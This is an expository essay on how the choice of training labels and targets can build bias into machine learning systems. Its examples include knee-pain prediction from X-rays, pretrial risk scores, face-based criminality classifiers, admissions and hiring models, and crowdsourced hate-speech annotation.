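The most direct evidence of pain is what the patient reports. For osteoarthritis of the knee, doctors also look at an X-ray, which radiologists grade from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. Researchers developed the scale in the 1950s, working with white British populations. Black patients report considerably more pain than white patients whose knees have the same grade. Earlier researchers mostly attributed the difference to causes outside the knee, such as stress, but the grade may be missing damage inside it.

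In 2021 a team led by the computer scientist Emma Pierson tested this by training a neural network to predict patients' own pain scores from their knee X-rays. The data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The team used 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients, with each observation covering one knee at one visit. They trained and tuned the network on 2,877 patients and kept the other 1,295, of whom 16% were Black, for the final test.

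Patients rated their pain through a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning worse pain. The radiologists' assessments still had a part in training. For each knee, the network reduced the loss

(*Y* − *Ŷ*)² + *λ* Σ (*C*ⱼ − *Ĉ*ⱼ)²

Here *Y* is the reported pain score, the *C*ⱼ are 19 features, including the grade, that radiologists had assessed, and the hats mark the network's predictions. The second term encouraged the network to learn medically meaningful features. The team chose that term's weight, *λ*, and the other settings by how well the network predicted pain.

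They then compared the network's pain prediction with the radiologist's grade as measures of how bad a knee was. For each measure they fitted

pain score = *a* + *b* × (patient is Black) + *c* × (severity)

so that *b* is the racial gap that remains between knees of equal severity. Without any measure of severity, Black patients' scores were 10.6 points worse. Adjusting for the radiologist's grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, and adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it to 6.1. The grade therefore accounted for 9% of the gap (95% confidence interval, 3% to 16%) and the network for 43% (33% to 56%). The network also accounted for more of the gaps by income and education than the grade did.

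*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes the study as novel because the researchers built an algorithm specifically to remedy health disparities. The study is also an example of taking discounted testimony seriously. Research has found that doctors and other observers judge pain differently depending on the patient's race. In training, by contrast, a pain score of 40 counted the same whoever reported it. The researchers used the patients' reports to test the experts' scale, whereas the usual practice is to treat the scale as objective and look for another explanation of the reports.

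The choice of measure could affect treatment. Among Black patients, 11% of knees had both severe pain and a high enough grade to make them likely candidates for knee replacement. When the team replaced the grade with the network's measure, while classing the same total number of knees as severe, the figure rose to 22%. They called this analysis speculative, because they had no data on how surgeons decided and could not test whether the additional patients would benefit.

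The cause of the pain is less clear. More than half of the racial gap remained after the adjustment, so the result only partly supports what co-author Jure Leskovec told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, that "The pain is in the knee". A summary from the UNC School of Medicine also points to psychological and social causes, including stress from systemic racism. Pierson's team could not determine which features of the knee the network was using.

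The network may have based its predictions partly on race. *Reading Race* (2021) found that neural networks can identify a patient's race from several kinds of medical image, including X-rays of the hand. Such a network might predict more pain for Black patients simply because they report more on average. Adjusting for its predictions would then shrink the racial gap in pain whatever the condition of their knees. Pierson's team replied that the predictions still tracked pain after they controlled for race, and did so better than the grade within racial groups. This shows that the network learned something besides race, though it may also have used race.

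In a more convincing experiment, they trained a network on data with no Black patients, so it could not have learned from that data that Black people report more pain. It still reduced the gap by about a fifth, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse samples reduced it by 4.9 times as much as the grade, on average. The team thinks diverse data let these networks learn signs of damage that they would otherwise miss. That is plausible, though recognizing race could account for some of the additional improvement.

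Other researchers have found that models can easily learn misleading shortcuts from this collection of X-rays. Dartmouth Health reports that its researchers trained models on the same images to "predict" with surprising accuracy whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that patients and their outcomes differed between the participating clinics, so a model might predict outcomes by recognising which clinic took the image. Pierson's team had checked for a signal specific to one clinic and found no evidence of it.

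Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, obtained a similar result for pain in general. Their network explained 14% of the variation in pain scores, compared with 16% for Pierson's network and 10% for the grade. It also identified 56% of the painful knees that radiologists had graded 0. But at a similar pain threshold, it wrongly flagged about 39% of the knees without such pain. Both studies used X-rays from the same Osteoarthritis Initiative patients, so the second is not an independent replication. The *Emory Knee Radiograph (MRKR) Dataset* (2024) would allow a better test, since it has pain scores and images from 83,011 other patients, about 40% of them African American.

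These models leave so much of the variation unexplained that they predict poorly for any one patient. A clinic that took a low prediction as a sign that a patient was exaggerating would be using patients' own testimony to create a new reason to doubt them.

### Rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending

The philosopher Gordon Hull argues that the choice of target in some machine learning systems results in testimonial injustice. Hull's examples are pretrial risk scores and programs that supposedly recognise criminals from their faces. Hull says the target in both is an inaccurate and unjust proxy for what the system is supposed to measure.

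Pretrial risk scores inform decisions that American judges make in hearings of two to five minutes, held within days of an arrest (Esthappan, *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, 2025). Judges consider how likely the defendant is to flee or be rearrested, then decide whether to detain them or release them with or without conditions. To build a risk tool, developers search past court data for factors that correlate with rearrest or failure to appear in court (The Intercept, 2020). They use rearrest because nobody has a complete record of who committed another crime.

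The difference between the two can be written out. Let *r* be the chance that a released person commits a new offence, *d* the chance that the police arrest someone who does, and *w* the chance that they arrest someone who does not. Then

P(rearrest) = *rd* + (1 − *r*)*w*

Suppose that 20% of the people in each of two groups reoffend. In the first group, the police arrest 50% of those who reoffend and 4% of those who do not. In the second group, where they patrol less, they arrest 30% and 1%. The rearrest rates are then 13.2% and 6.8%. A tool trained on these records would rate the first group as almost twice as risky, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. Every entry could be accurate, since the people recorded as arrested were arrested. The tool would also pass the calibration test above if rearrest were the outcome, just as the hospital algorithm passed when the outcome was cost.

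Rearrest is probably a more misleading measure of reoffending for some offences than for others. Police mostly learn of drug possession by looking for it, while victims report most robberies themselves. Rearrest for a violent felony is therefore probably a better target than rearrest for any offence, though it still includes innocent people and misses offenders the police never catch.

The Computing Community Consortium's *National Institute of Justice RFI Response* (2024) recommends that tools report a specific probability, such as a 7% chance of rearrest for a violent felony before trial, instead of a label like "high risk". Cristopher Moore, one of the researchers behind similar advice from the Santa Fe Institute, thinks such labels are too easy to misinterpret. Reporting a probability would partly answer Hull, because the tool would be presented as measuring only rearrest, which is what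 it does measure. But it would not change the 13.2% and 6.8%, and a judge who wants to know whether someone is dangerous may still treat the probability of rearrest as the answer.

It is harder to say whether a bad target amounts to testimonial injustice. A pretrial tool takes no testimony, and the defendant may not have said anything that could be disbelieved. Hull's claim fits better with Fricker's pre-emptive silencing, or with Anderson's example of an outdated list of expert witnesses.

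If officers stop people in one group more often because they distrust them, a risk score based on rearrest will reflect that distrust when a court uses it. If they make more arrests in a district only because it is close to the police station, the score is just as wrong, but Fricker would not call the error testimonial injustice. Rearrest data probably reflect both causes. Hull's charge is therefore most persuasive where there is evidence of prejudiced policing and the judge relies on the score instead of listening to the defendant, which is a real risk in a hearing that lasts a few minutes.

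Hull also argues that epistemic injustice explains what goes wrong in such systems better than the more usual concern with procedural fairness. The invented rearrest figures give this some support, since they show that a tool can apply the same rule to everyone, make equally accurate forecasts for both groups, and still misrepresent one of them. But Obermeyer and colleagues explain the same kind of failure as a measurement problem, which they call label choice bias, without needing to show that anyone was wronged as a knower. Their account is enough for finding and correcting the error, though Hull's is more useful for asking whose knowledge the developers ignored when they chose the target.

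### Convictions as a stand-in for criminality

The hospital researchers could replace a poor target with a better one, but there may be no better target for Hull's other example. In *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images* (2016), Wu and Zhang trained four kinds of classifier to separate "criminals" from "non-criminals" using 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men. The most accurate, a neural network, was right 89.5% of the time. Wu and Zhang presented automation as an escape from human prejudice. They wrote that a classifier has "absolutely no subjective baggages" and no biases from past experience, race, religion or politics.

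The labels still came from human institutions. The abstract described the criminals as convicted, but 330 of the 730 were wanted suspects whose photographs the Chinese police had published. Even a conviction is uncertain evidence of a crime. In *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) point out that about 95% of American convictions follow a plea deal. They cite a finding that 15% of people later exonerated had pleaded guilty, and that the figure was 66% for drug crimes.

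Bowyer and colleagues also argue that perfect court records would not solve the problem. They imagine photographs of one person taken at different times: before ever thinking of a crime, while planning one, after committing it, in prison, and after release. A developer must decide which of these to label "criminal". Labelling all of them assumes that some people are born criminals and that it shows in their faces. Labelling only the later ones assumes that planning a crime, committing it or being convicted changes a person's face. The law can also change what counts as a crime without anyone's face changing. Marital rape, for example, became a crime across the American states only between the 1970s and the 1990s.

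If faces do not reveal criminality, the sources of the photographs may explain the 89.5% accuracy. All the criminals' pictures came from the police and all the non-criminals' from the internet, so a classifier could separate the two groups by any consistent difference between the sources. Bowyer and colleagues found the same flaw in a later study that reported 97% accuracy. Its "criminal" pictures were scanned from printed police mugshots, which show only that someone was arrested, while the others were photographs of live people from several unrelated collections.

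Wu and Zhang had anticipated part of this objection. They cropped the images to the face, standardised the lighting, removed compression artefacts and added noise to hide traces of particular cameras. They also gave the photographs random labels, and found that the classifiers then did no better than guessing. This is good evidence against overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples. But the classifiers may still have relied on differences between the photographs' sources, because random labels also remove any connection between label and source.

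Their reply to critics, *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, disclosed more about those sources. The criminals' pictures were government identity portraits, while most of the others were taken for the websites of organisations such as estate agents and law firms. Wu and Zhang had no data on the men's social class and expected controlling for it to make the classifiers less accurate. Critics suggested that the network had learned to detect smiles. Wu and Zhang answered that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles, only somewhat more relaxed faces among the non-criminals. A man posing for his employer's website has an obvious reason to look more relaxed, and Wu and Zhang conceded that they had not controlled for such faint expressions.

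They admitted that treating convictions as ground truth had been "a serious oversight". But they maintained that machine learning is neutral and would have an undeniable advantage in objectivity if the labels were free of human bias. They thought trained experts could work towards this by making sure that legal decisions did not depend on the appearance of the accused. They thereby conceded most of the critics' point, since the objectivity would then have to come from the people who supply the labels. Unbiased labels would also not resolve Bowyer's objection, because even an unbiased court decides only whether someone broke a particular law.

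Wu and Zhang accused journalists of ignoring base rates. They took China's crime rate to be 0.36%, and assumed that the network flagged 89% of criminals and 7% of everyone else. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged man is a criminal is

(0.89 × 0.0036) / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) ≈ 4.4%

They meant this to reassure people, and said they strongly opposed any practical use of the method. Hull draws the opposite conclusion, because if the police did use it, a 4% chance would outweigh almost anything the man could say for himself. Hull adds that a police force looking for a reason to watch someone would care more about relative risk. On the same figures, a man the network did not flag has about a 0.04% chance of being a criminal, so the police could describe a flagged man as a hundred times more likely to be one.

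## Past human evaluations as training labels

Employers and universities rarely have an independent measure of the merit they seek, and they cannot know how well rejected applicants would have done. Developers therefore usually train screening programs on earlier selectors' judgments, using their scores, grades or yes-or-no decisions as labels.

In the 1970s, Dr Franglen, a member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, analysed how the school's selectors chose candidates for interview and adjusted a program until, by 1979, its scores correlated 90–95% with theirs. The school hoped to save work and remove inconsistencies between selectors, and by 1982 the program did all the initial selection. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and people from ethnic minorities had a lower chance of an interview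 whatever their academic record.

According to *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants to St George's each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. The editorial noted that, rather than adding bias, the program was "merely reflecting that already in the system". The school accepted the findings of an official inquiry and revised its admissions (Hansard, 1988). St George's had a better record than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster. The editorial found this comparison more worrying than reassuring.

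The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin later used machine learning for a similar purpose. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013), in *GRADE*, describe a model trained on 1,467 past PhD applications to predict whether the admissions committee would accept each new applicant. Reviewers read only the middle-ranked files in full and quickly checked the model's score on the rest, which cut reviewing time by an estimated 74%. One of the most influential features was the committee's past admission rate for applicants from the same institution. If the committee had often rejected a college's graduates, that record counted against later applicants from the college, regardless of why the earlier ones were rejected.

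Waters and Miikkulainen also tried giving the model each applicant's gender, ethnicity and national origin. The trained model gave all three a weight of zero, which they took as a sign that the department decided on academic merit. This inference is weak because their training method penalises every non-zero weight, and it kept only 58 of 427 features. A zero weight on gender means that gender added little to the predictions once the model had the other features, which may have contained much of the same information. Critics quoted by Inside Higher Ed made this point about women's colleges, historically Black universities, and letters that call women "caring" rather than "assertive". Nobody appears to have compared the scores of different groups, which would have been a better test.

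The department stopped using GRADE in 2020. A university spokesperson said the system had become too difficult to maintain, while the department, in a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database, cited the potential to encode bias.

Virginia Tech now has one person and one AI model score each applicant's essays, instead of two people. Fortune (2025) reports that the university trained the model on past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric. According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), people make all the final decisions, and another person reads the essay if the two scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale. This rule should catch a careless reader's mistakes. But if past readers scored some group's essays too low and the model learned to do the same, a current reader with the same habit would give similar scores, and the rule would not catch the error. The university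 says its researchers tested the model for fairness.

### Adding a known bias to real scores

In a real archive, it is hard to tell how much of a difference between groups comes from prejudice, because nobody has the correct scores. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, avoided this problem by adding the bias themselves. They used 1,112 applications from the 2025–26 admissions round of a large master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, mostly between 10 and 17, and the researchers treated these scores as correct.

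They then created biased labels by adding a random amount to each man's score and subtracting a random amount from each woman's. These amounts had a mean of *b* and a standard deviation of 1, so the bias favored men over women by an average of 2*b*. The researchers tried values of *b* from 0 to 2.5.

A model can't work directly with an essay or a letter, so they converted the documents into text embeddings, lists of numbers in which texts with similar content get similar values. Each application became about 1,000 numbers. The researchers left out gender and other explicit demographic information, but a simple model could still predict gender from the embeddings. Given one man and one woman at random, it would rank the man as more likely to be male 99.6% of the time. (This measure is called AUC, and guessing gives 50%.)

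Isley and colleagues measured bias by adapting a method social scientists use to study discrimination. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan had sent employers job applications that differed only in the applicant's name. Applications with names such as Lakisha and Jamal got fewer callbacks than those with names such as Emily and Greg. Isley and colleagues used language models to produce a male and a female version of each application, changing names, pronouns, titles and details such as membership of a fraternity or sorority. They defined the scoring model's bias as the average score of the male versions minus that of the female versions.

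Write *Y* for the true score and *B* for the bias added to it, so that the model trains on *Y* + *B*. Let π(*x*) be the probability that application *x* comes from a man, judging only from its embedding. Since the model predicts the average label of applications that look the same to it, and *B* here depends only on gender,

prediction(*x*) = *μ*(*x*) + *β*_f + (*β*_m − *β*_f) π(*x*)

where *μ*(*x*) is what the model would have predicted after training on true scores, and *β*_m and *β*_f are the average bias in men's and women's labels. The more an application resembles a man's, the more of the men's advantage it receives. Subtracting the female version's prediction from the male version's and averaging over all applications gives

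bias = (bias with true labels) + (*β*_m − *β*_f) × average of [π(male version) − π(female version)]

The model's bias equals the bias it would have if trained on true labels, plus the gap in label bias between the groups multiplied by how strongly the representation reveals the group. That last factor is 0 if swapping the applicant's gender leaves the embedding's apparent gender unchanged, and 1 if the swap changes it completely.

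For these embeddings the factor was 0.91. The bias with true labels was −0.64, meaning that the model favoured the female versions slightly. With *b* = 1, the gap in label bias is 2, and

−0.64 + 2 × 0.91 = 1.18

The model would therefore score the male version of an application 1.18 points above the female version. At *b* = 2.5 the difference would be 3.91 points, on a scale where most applicants are within seven points of each other. The estimate of −0.64 is uncertain (±0.56), but the measured biases broadly followed the formula as *b* increased.

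If the school had admitted the 20% of applicants with the highest predicted scores, the share of women would have fallen to practically zero at *b* = 2.5. The average true score of those admitted would have fallen too, because less qualified men would have taken the places of more qualified women.

### Clues that remain after deletion

Under the formula, a model can't pass on a group's disadvantage if it has no information about the group, but removing that information is difficult. Isley and colleagues also tried hiding gender by replacing names with placeholders, changing "he" and "she" to "they", neutralising other explicit signs of gender and computing new embeddings. The AUC for predicting gender fell, but only to 81.3%.

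Their own audit would not reveal the problem. Once redaction has removed everything that distinguishes the male version of an application from the female one, the two are identical and must receive the same score, so the measured bias is zero by construction. But the remaining text still gives real women a lower average π(*x*) than real men, so women receive less of the advantage in the labels. A company could truthfully report that changing the name on an application does not change its tool's score, even while the tool continued to mark women down.

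The remaining clues are proxies for group membership. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) studied these proxies using 4,100 invented résumés for jobs in Singapore. The résumés had no names, but most listed languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Language models identified ethnicity and gender almost perfectly. Languages were enough to identify ethnicity, and activities, volunteering and hobbies together were enough to identify gender. Across 18 models, the results generally favoured résumés with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, although the qualifications for each job were identical. The researchers chose stereotypical details, such as building custom PCs for men and baking for women, so ordinary résumés would probably be harder to classify.

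Real documents vary in how much they reveal about gender. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) analysed 8,992 letters written for applicants to an American anaesthesiology training programme. They replaced names with placeholders and male terms with their female equivalents, and the best of their three classifiers then identified gender correctly in 63% of cases. Always answering "man" would have been correct for 69% of the letters, although the researchers call their result well above chance. On macro F1, which gives both sexes equal weight, the classifier scored 0.58, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, so these letters revealed gender only weakly. Words such as "delightful" and "humanitarian" were more associated with women, and "military" and "combat" with men.

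If developers kept deleting words from résumés until nothing revealed gender, they would eventually delete qualifications too. Military service, for example, may be both a clue to an applicant's gender and relevant experience. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, tested such deletions on 709,000 résumés from IT firms. Removing the words that predicted gender eliminated much of the information about it, but after a certain point the screening algorithm performed worse.

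Deleting names reduces bias when nothing else distinguishes the groups. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested language models on Japanese job candidates. When names were included, women scored 0.139 points higher than men, and removing the names reduced this difference by 0.135. Without names, the male and female versions were word-for-word identical, which is rarely true of two real applicants.

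The women's advantage in that experiment also shows that hiring models do not always repeat the prejudices of past employers. A general-purpose language model has not been trained on one employer's decisions, so the formula does not predict the direction of its bias. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited fourteen such models. The only one from 2023 preferred applicants with white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points, but the bias reversed in later generations. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that language models favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. These effects were small in models trained only on ordinary text and much larger after further training to follow human norms and preferences.

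### Missing features and Amazon's recruiting tool

Isley and colleagues' model favoured the female versions by 0.64 points even when it learned from the true scores. Their second result explains how a model can treat groups differently without any bias in its labels. For a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results,

bias = Σ *s*ⱼ*α*ⱼ

*s*ⱼ is the average change in feature *j* when an application switches from female to male, and *α*ⱼ is the weight that training gives to that feature. This sum can be nonzero even when the labels are correct. If the features omit something relevant that is more common in one group, training can put weight on signs of gender as a substitute for it.

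Suppose that public service adds two points to an applicant's true score, and that 60% of women and 30% of men have done some. If the features reveal gender but not public service, the best prediction adds 1.2 points for every woman and 0.6 for every man. Changing a man's name to a woman's would then raise his predicted score by 0.6 points, even though every label is correct.

The admissions data support this explanation. When the researchers added features that the embeddings had captured poorly, including details of past academic performance, the bias practically disappeared. After adjusting for applicants' qualifications, they also found no clear difference between the scores officers gave men and women. Men scored 0.17 points higher (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.41).

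In 2014, Amazon began building a recruiting tool, since abandoned, to rate job applicants from one to five stars. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) describes the project based on interviews with five people familiar with it. Engineers created 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained them on résumés Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015, the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

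Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but this did not guarantee that they wouldn't use other proxies. It had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

The usual explanation is that Amazon had preferred men in the past and the models learned this preference. The male majority among applicants does not prove this, because the word "women's" should not have predicted rejection if the company had hired women and men at the same rate. Isley and colleagues suggest that missing features might be responsible instead. For instance, male applicants may have had more of some experience the jobs required, and the roughly 50,000 terms the models recognised may not have captured it. A word that identified women would then have predicted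 rejection even if every past decision had been fair.

Some evidence suggests that the features were poor. The tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, which Dastin's sources blamed on problems with the data. But this is also compatible with prejudiced hiring, and Dastin does not specify what outcome the models predicted. Only Amazon could have settled the question, for example by adding more information about applicants' experience and seeing whether the penalty shrank. A qualified woman who lost stars for captaining a women's chess club was worse off in either case, but the answer would have mattered for the repair, since poor features and prejudiced decisions need different fixes.

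### Choosing features instead of deleting them

Besides redaction, Isley and colleagues tested two established remedies that try to remove gender from an otherwise unchanged model. One of them, orthogonalization, adjusts the features so that they no longer correlate with gender. If it works completely, the admitted class must have the same proportion of women as the applicant pool, even when the women who applied are better qualified on average. In the experiment, the class it selected had lower true scores than the one selected by the best method, and the audit still showed a moderate bias. The researchers warn that orthogonalization might also count as illegal gender balancing in the United States.

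Marginalization changes the prediction rather than the features. The model scores both the male and the female version of an application and gives the applicant a weighted average of the two. This brings the audit bias to zero, but it can remove information along with prejudice. In the invented example of public service, an equal weighting would credit everyone with 0.9 points. Women as a group would get 0.3 points less than they had earned, and men 0.3 more. Something similar seems to have happened with the real applications. Marginalization did better overall than the other established remedies, but it still admitted substantially fewer women than the best method, and the class it admitted was weaker.

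The best method was to start with no features and add only those that admissions officers considered relevant. The researchers worked with the programme's staff to create a rubric of 396 items, with 335 from transcripts, 39 from letters of recommendation, 14 from essays and eight from résumés. The items included grades in calculus, years of work in a particular sector and the strength of a recommender's endorsement. A language model read each application and filled in the values, and a simple statistical model then learned from the biased labels how to weight them.

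The rubric features predicted gender poorly, with an AUC of 61.7%. The resulting models had almost no audit bias at any value of *b* and admitted the classes with the best gender balance and the highest true scores. They also did well when judged by applicants' earlier grades and test scores, though not always better than the alternatives. Even models with a random tenth of the features showed little bias, but models with more features selected better classes.

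A model with both the rubric features and the embeddings did worse than one with the rubric alone. More information usually improves predictions, but Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, explain why it can make them worse when the labels are biased. They show that developers should leave out a feature if, with the other features held fixed, it correlates with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other.

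Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives where police patrol heavily. That person has probably committed fewer offences, yet is more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to a model would make it better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting offences. Similarly, Isley and colleagues found that adding embeddings helped their model predict the biased scores but made it less accurate about the true scores.

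The bias in the main experiment was simpler than real prejudice is likely to be. It depended only on gender and lowered women's scores by the same average amount whatever their applications contained. A real selector might give women full credit for their grades but discount their leadership experience. A model could then learn to put too little weight on leadership, even if the rubric included it.

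The researchers tested a related case by giving an advantage to applicants who had studied business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric models still showed almost no audit bias and admitted more women than the embedding models. But as the advantage grew, the classes they selected had lower true scores, which eventually fell below those of the classes the embedding models selected. The rubric included the applicants' subjects, so the model could learn to overvalue them directly.

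The choice of "true" scores also favoured the rubric. The officers had produced those scores using a scoring guide. The researchers built the rubric from the same guide and revised the rubric when the model's scores differed dramatically from the officers' judgment. If the officers undervalue some kind of experience, the rubric may leave it out, and comparison with the true scores will not reveal the omission. To check this, the researchers repeated the exercise with students' first-year grades in quantitative courses as the true outcome. The rubric models again chose stronger students than the embedding models. This is useful independent evidence, but it covers only students the programme had already admitted.

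Some rubric items record other people's evaluations. If a recommender describes a woman less favourably than an equally able man, even an accurate score for the strength of the endorsement will reflect that unfairness. The language model that fills in the rubric may also introduce errors. When the researchers switched an applicant's apparent gender, most items hardly changed, but a few shifted detectably. The researchers did not repeat the scoring with a different language model. A rubric does at least let applicants and officers see the criteria and argue about them, which is difficult with 1,000 unlabelled numbers.

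## Paid annotators and majority votes

An admissions office has past decisions for a model to learn from, but there is no archive of which tweets are offensive or which chatbot answers are better, so developers pay people to label them. These annotators mostly work through crowdsourcing platforms or outsourcing companies, judging one item after another according to the client's instructions.

### From a post to a stored label

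To build a dataset of offensive tweets, researchers first select the tweets and write guidelines that define the labels. They then recruit annotators through a platform, which shows each tweet to several of them, usually without information about its author. Finally, they merge the judgments into one label per tweet. A model trained on the dataset normally receives only that label, so a tweet that split the annotators three to two counts the same as one they all agreed on.

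Researchers built two widely used Twitter datasets this way. For the first, published in 2017, they searched Twitter for 1,000 terms from an online database of hate speech. At least three annotators labelled each of about 25,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither. For the second, published in 2018, five annotators labelled each of about 100,000 tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

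*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) lists several ways of merging annotators' judgments. Researchers can take a majority vote, have one person settle ties or check every item, or use a statistical model that estimates how reliable each annotator is.

### Why more votes can make a label worse

Majority voting works well if annotators are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently. It fails when most of them share a misunderstanding.

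Suppose that a harmless post is written in a dialect. Of the annotators on the platform, 80% are outsiders to the dialect, and 70% of them would call the post offensive. The other 20% are insiders, and only 20% of them would. The chance that a randomly chosen annotator says "offensive" is

*p* = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60

With an odd number *n* of annotators, the chance that a majority says so is

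P(majority says "offensive") = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* annotators from *n*.

| Annotators per post | Chance of the label "offensive", mixed pool | Chance of the label "offensive", insiders only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% |
| 3 | 65% | 10% |
| 9 | 73% | 2% |

With 101 annotators from the mixed pool, the majority would choose the wrong label about 98% of the time. Extra votes remove noise, but they also make the majority almost certain to follow a moderate lean in the pool, whether that lean is right or wrong. Insiders would have to make up 40% of this pool for a single judgment to be as likely to be right as wrong.

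Dataset builders often report annotator agreement as a sign of quality. In the mixed pool, two random annotators give this post the same label 52% of the time. If the builders removed every insider, agreement would rise to 58%, but the labels would get worse. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, argues that standard agreement measures encourage this mistake.

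### Weighting annotators by their agreement

A majority vote gives a careless annotator as much weight as an expert. As an alternative, Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates even when nobody knows the true answers. They were concerned with errors in patient records, but annotation projects now use the method widely. Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation for one software version, describes two alternating steps.

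The first step estimates the true label of each item from the votes and the current error rates:

P(true label is *c*, given the votes) ∝ *π*(*c*) × Π *e*ᵥᵥ(*v* | *c*)

Here *π*(*c*) is how common label *c* is, and the product is taken over each annotator *w*'s probability of voting *v* when the true label is *c*. The second step treats these estimated labels as the truth and recalculates every annotator's error rates from them. The software repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

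Since the true labels are unknown, the method has to infer each annotator's reliability from agreement with other annotators. In *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations*, Braylan, Marabella and colleagues (2023) call this "a popularity contest for labels", but note that the method did very well in comparisons across many datasets.

To see how a majority vote can go wrong, suppose four outsiders and one insider label 100 posts. Fifty are harmless posts in standard English, 25 are abusive, and 25 are harmless posts in the dialect. Everyone judges the first 75 correctly, but only the insider judges the dialect posts correctly. The outsiders call all of them offensive.

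A majority vote, the usual starting point, labels 50 posts offensive. By those labels, the outsiders made no mistakes, while the insider missed 25 of the 50 offensive posts. A "not offensive" from the insider then only halves the odds that a post is offensive. If the software assumes a 5% error rate for each outsider, an "offensive" from one of them multiplies the odds by 19. Repeating the steps doesn't change the labels. The only annotator who understood the dialect gets the lowest estimated reliability, an unintended credibility deficit.

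Dawid and Skene's model assumes that annotators' errors are independent once the true label is fixed, so it wrongly counts one misunderstanding shared by four people as four separate pieces of evidence.

Braylan and colleagues warn that merging labels can amplify a systematic bias. As a partial remedy, they suggest including some items whose correct labels are already known. If a dialect speaker wrote those test answers, they would expose the errors of annotators who don't know the dialect. But a client who shared those annotators' misunderstanding would mark a dialect speaker wrong, and might then remove that person. *DAiSEE* (2016), which presents a set of video clips labelled for viewers' engagement and other states, discarded every annotator whose agreement with its own test answers fell below 0.5 before applying Dawid and Skene's method to the rest.

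### Hate-speech labels and African American English

African American English is a group of dialects with consistent grammatical rules, common among Black Americans but not limited to them. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined how annotators had labelled tweets in these dialects in the two Twitter datasets described above. They used software to estimate the probability that each tweet was in African American English. This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first dataset and 0.35 with "abusive" in the second.

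Some of this correlation may come from how the researchers collected the tweets. A search for terms from a hate-speech database can find words that Black speakers have reclaimed and use with each other in a friendly way. A model trained on the labels would still learn to associate the dialect with offence.

Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on each dataset to see whether this happened. Among tweets that the first dataset's annotators had not labelled offensive, the classifier flagged 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%), probably because annotators had labelled so many of the African American English tweets offensive that mistakes on the rest hardly affected the total. A developer who checked only each group's accuracy would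 have concluded that the classifier served Black users better.

They also ran the classifiers on other tweets. In a collection of 56 million, the first classifier gave tweets in African American English an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned English. Among users who had reported their own race, the averages were 20.0% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors. Calling these gaps bias requires assuming that the average tweet is equally offensive in both dialects, and Sap's team states this assumption. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five datasets and found systematic racial bias in all of them. Davidson and Weber had helped create the first of the two datasets that Sap's team studied.

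A further experiment avoided that assumption by keeping the tweets the same and changing only the instructions. Sap and colleagues selected 1,351 tweets and collected five judgments of each under three conditions, with different annotators in each. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third was asked to consider the author's likely race. When asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone, annotators answered "yes" 42.5% of the time without extra information, 33.1% with the dialect and 30.1% with the race prompt.

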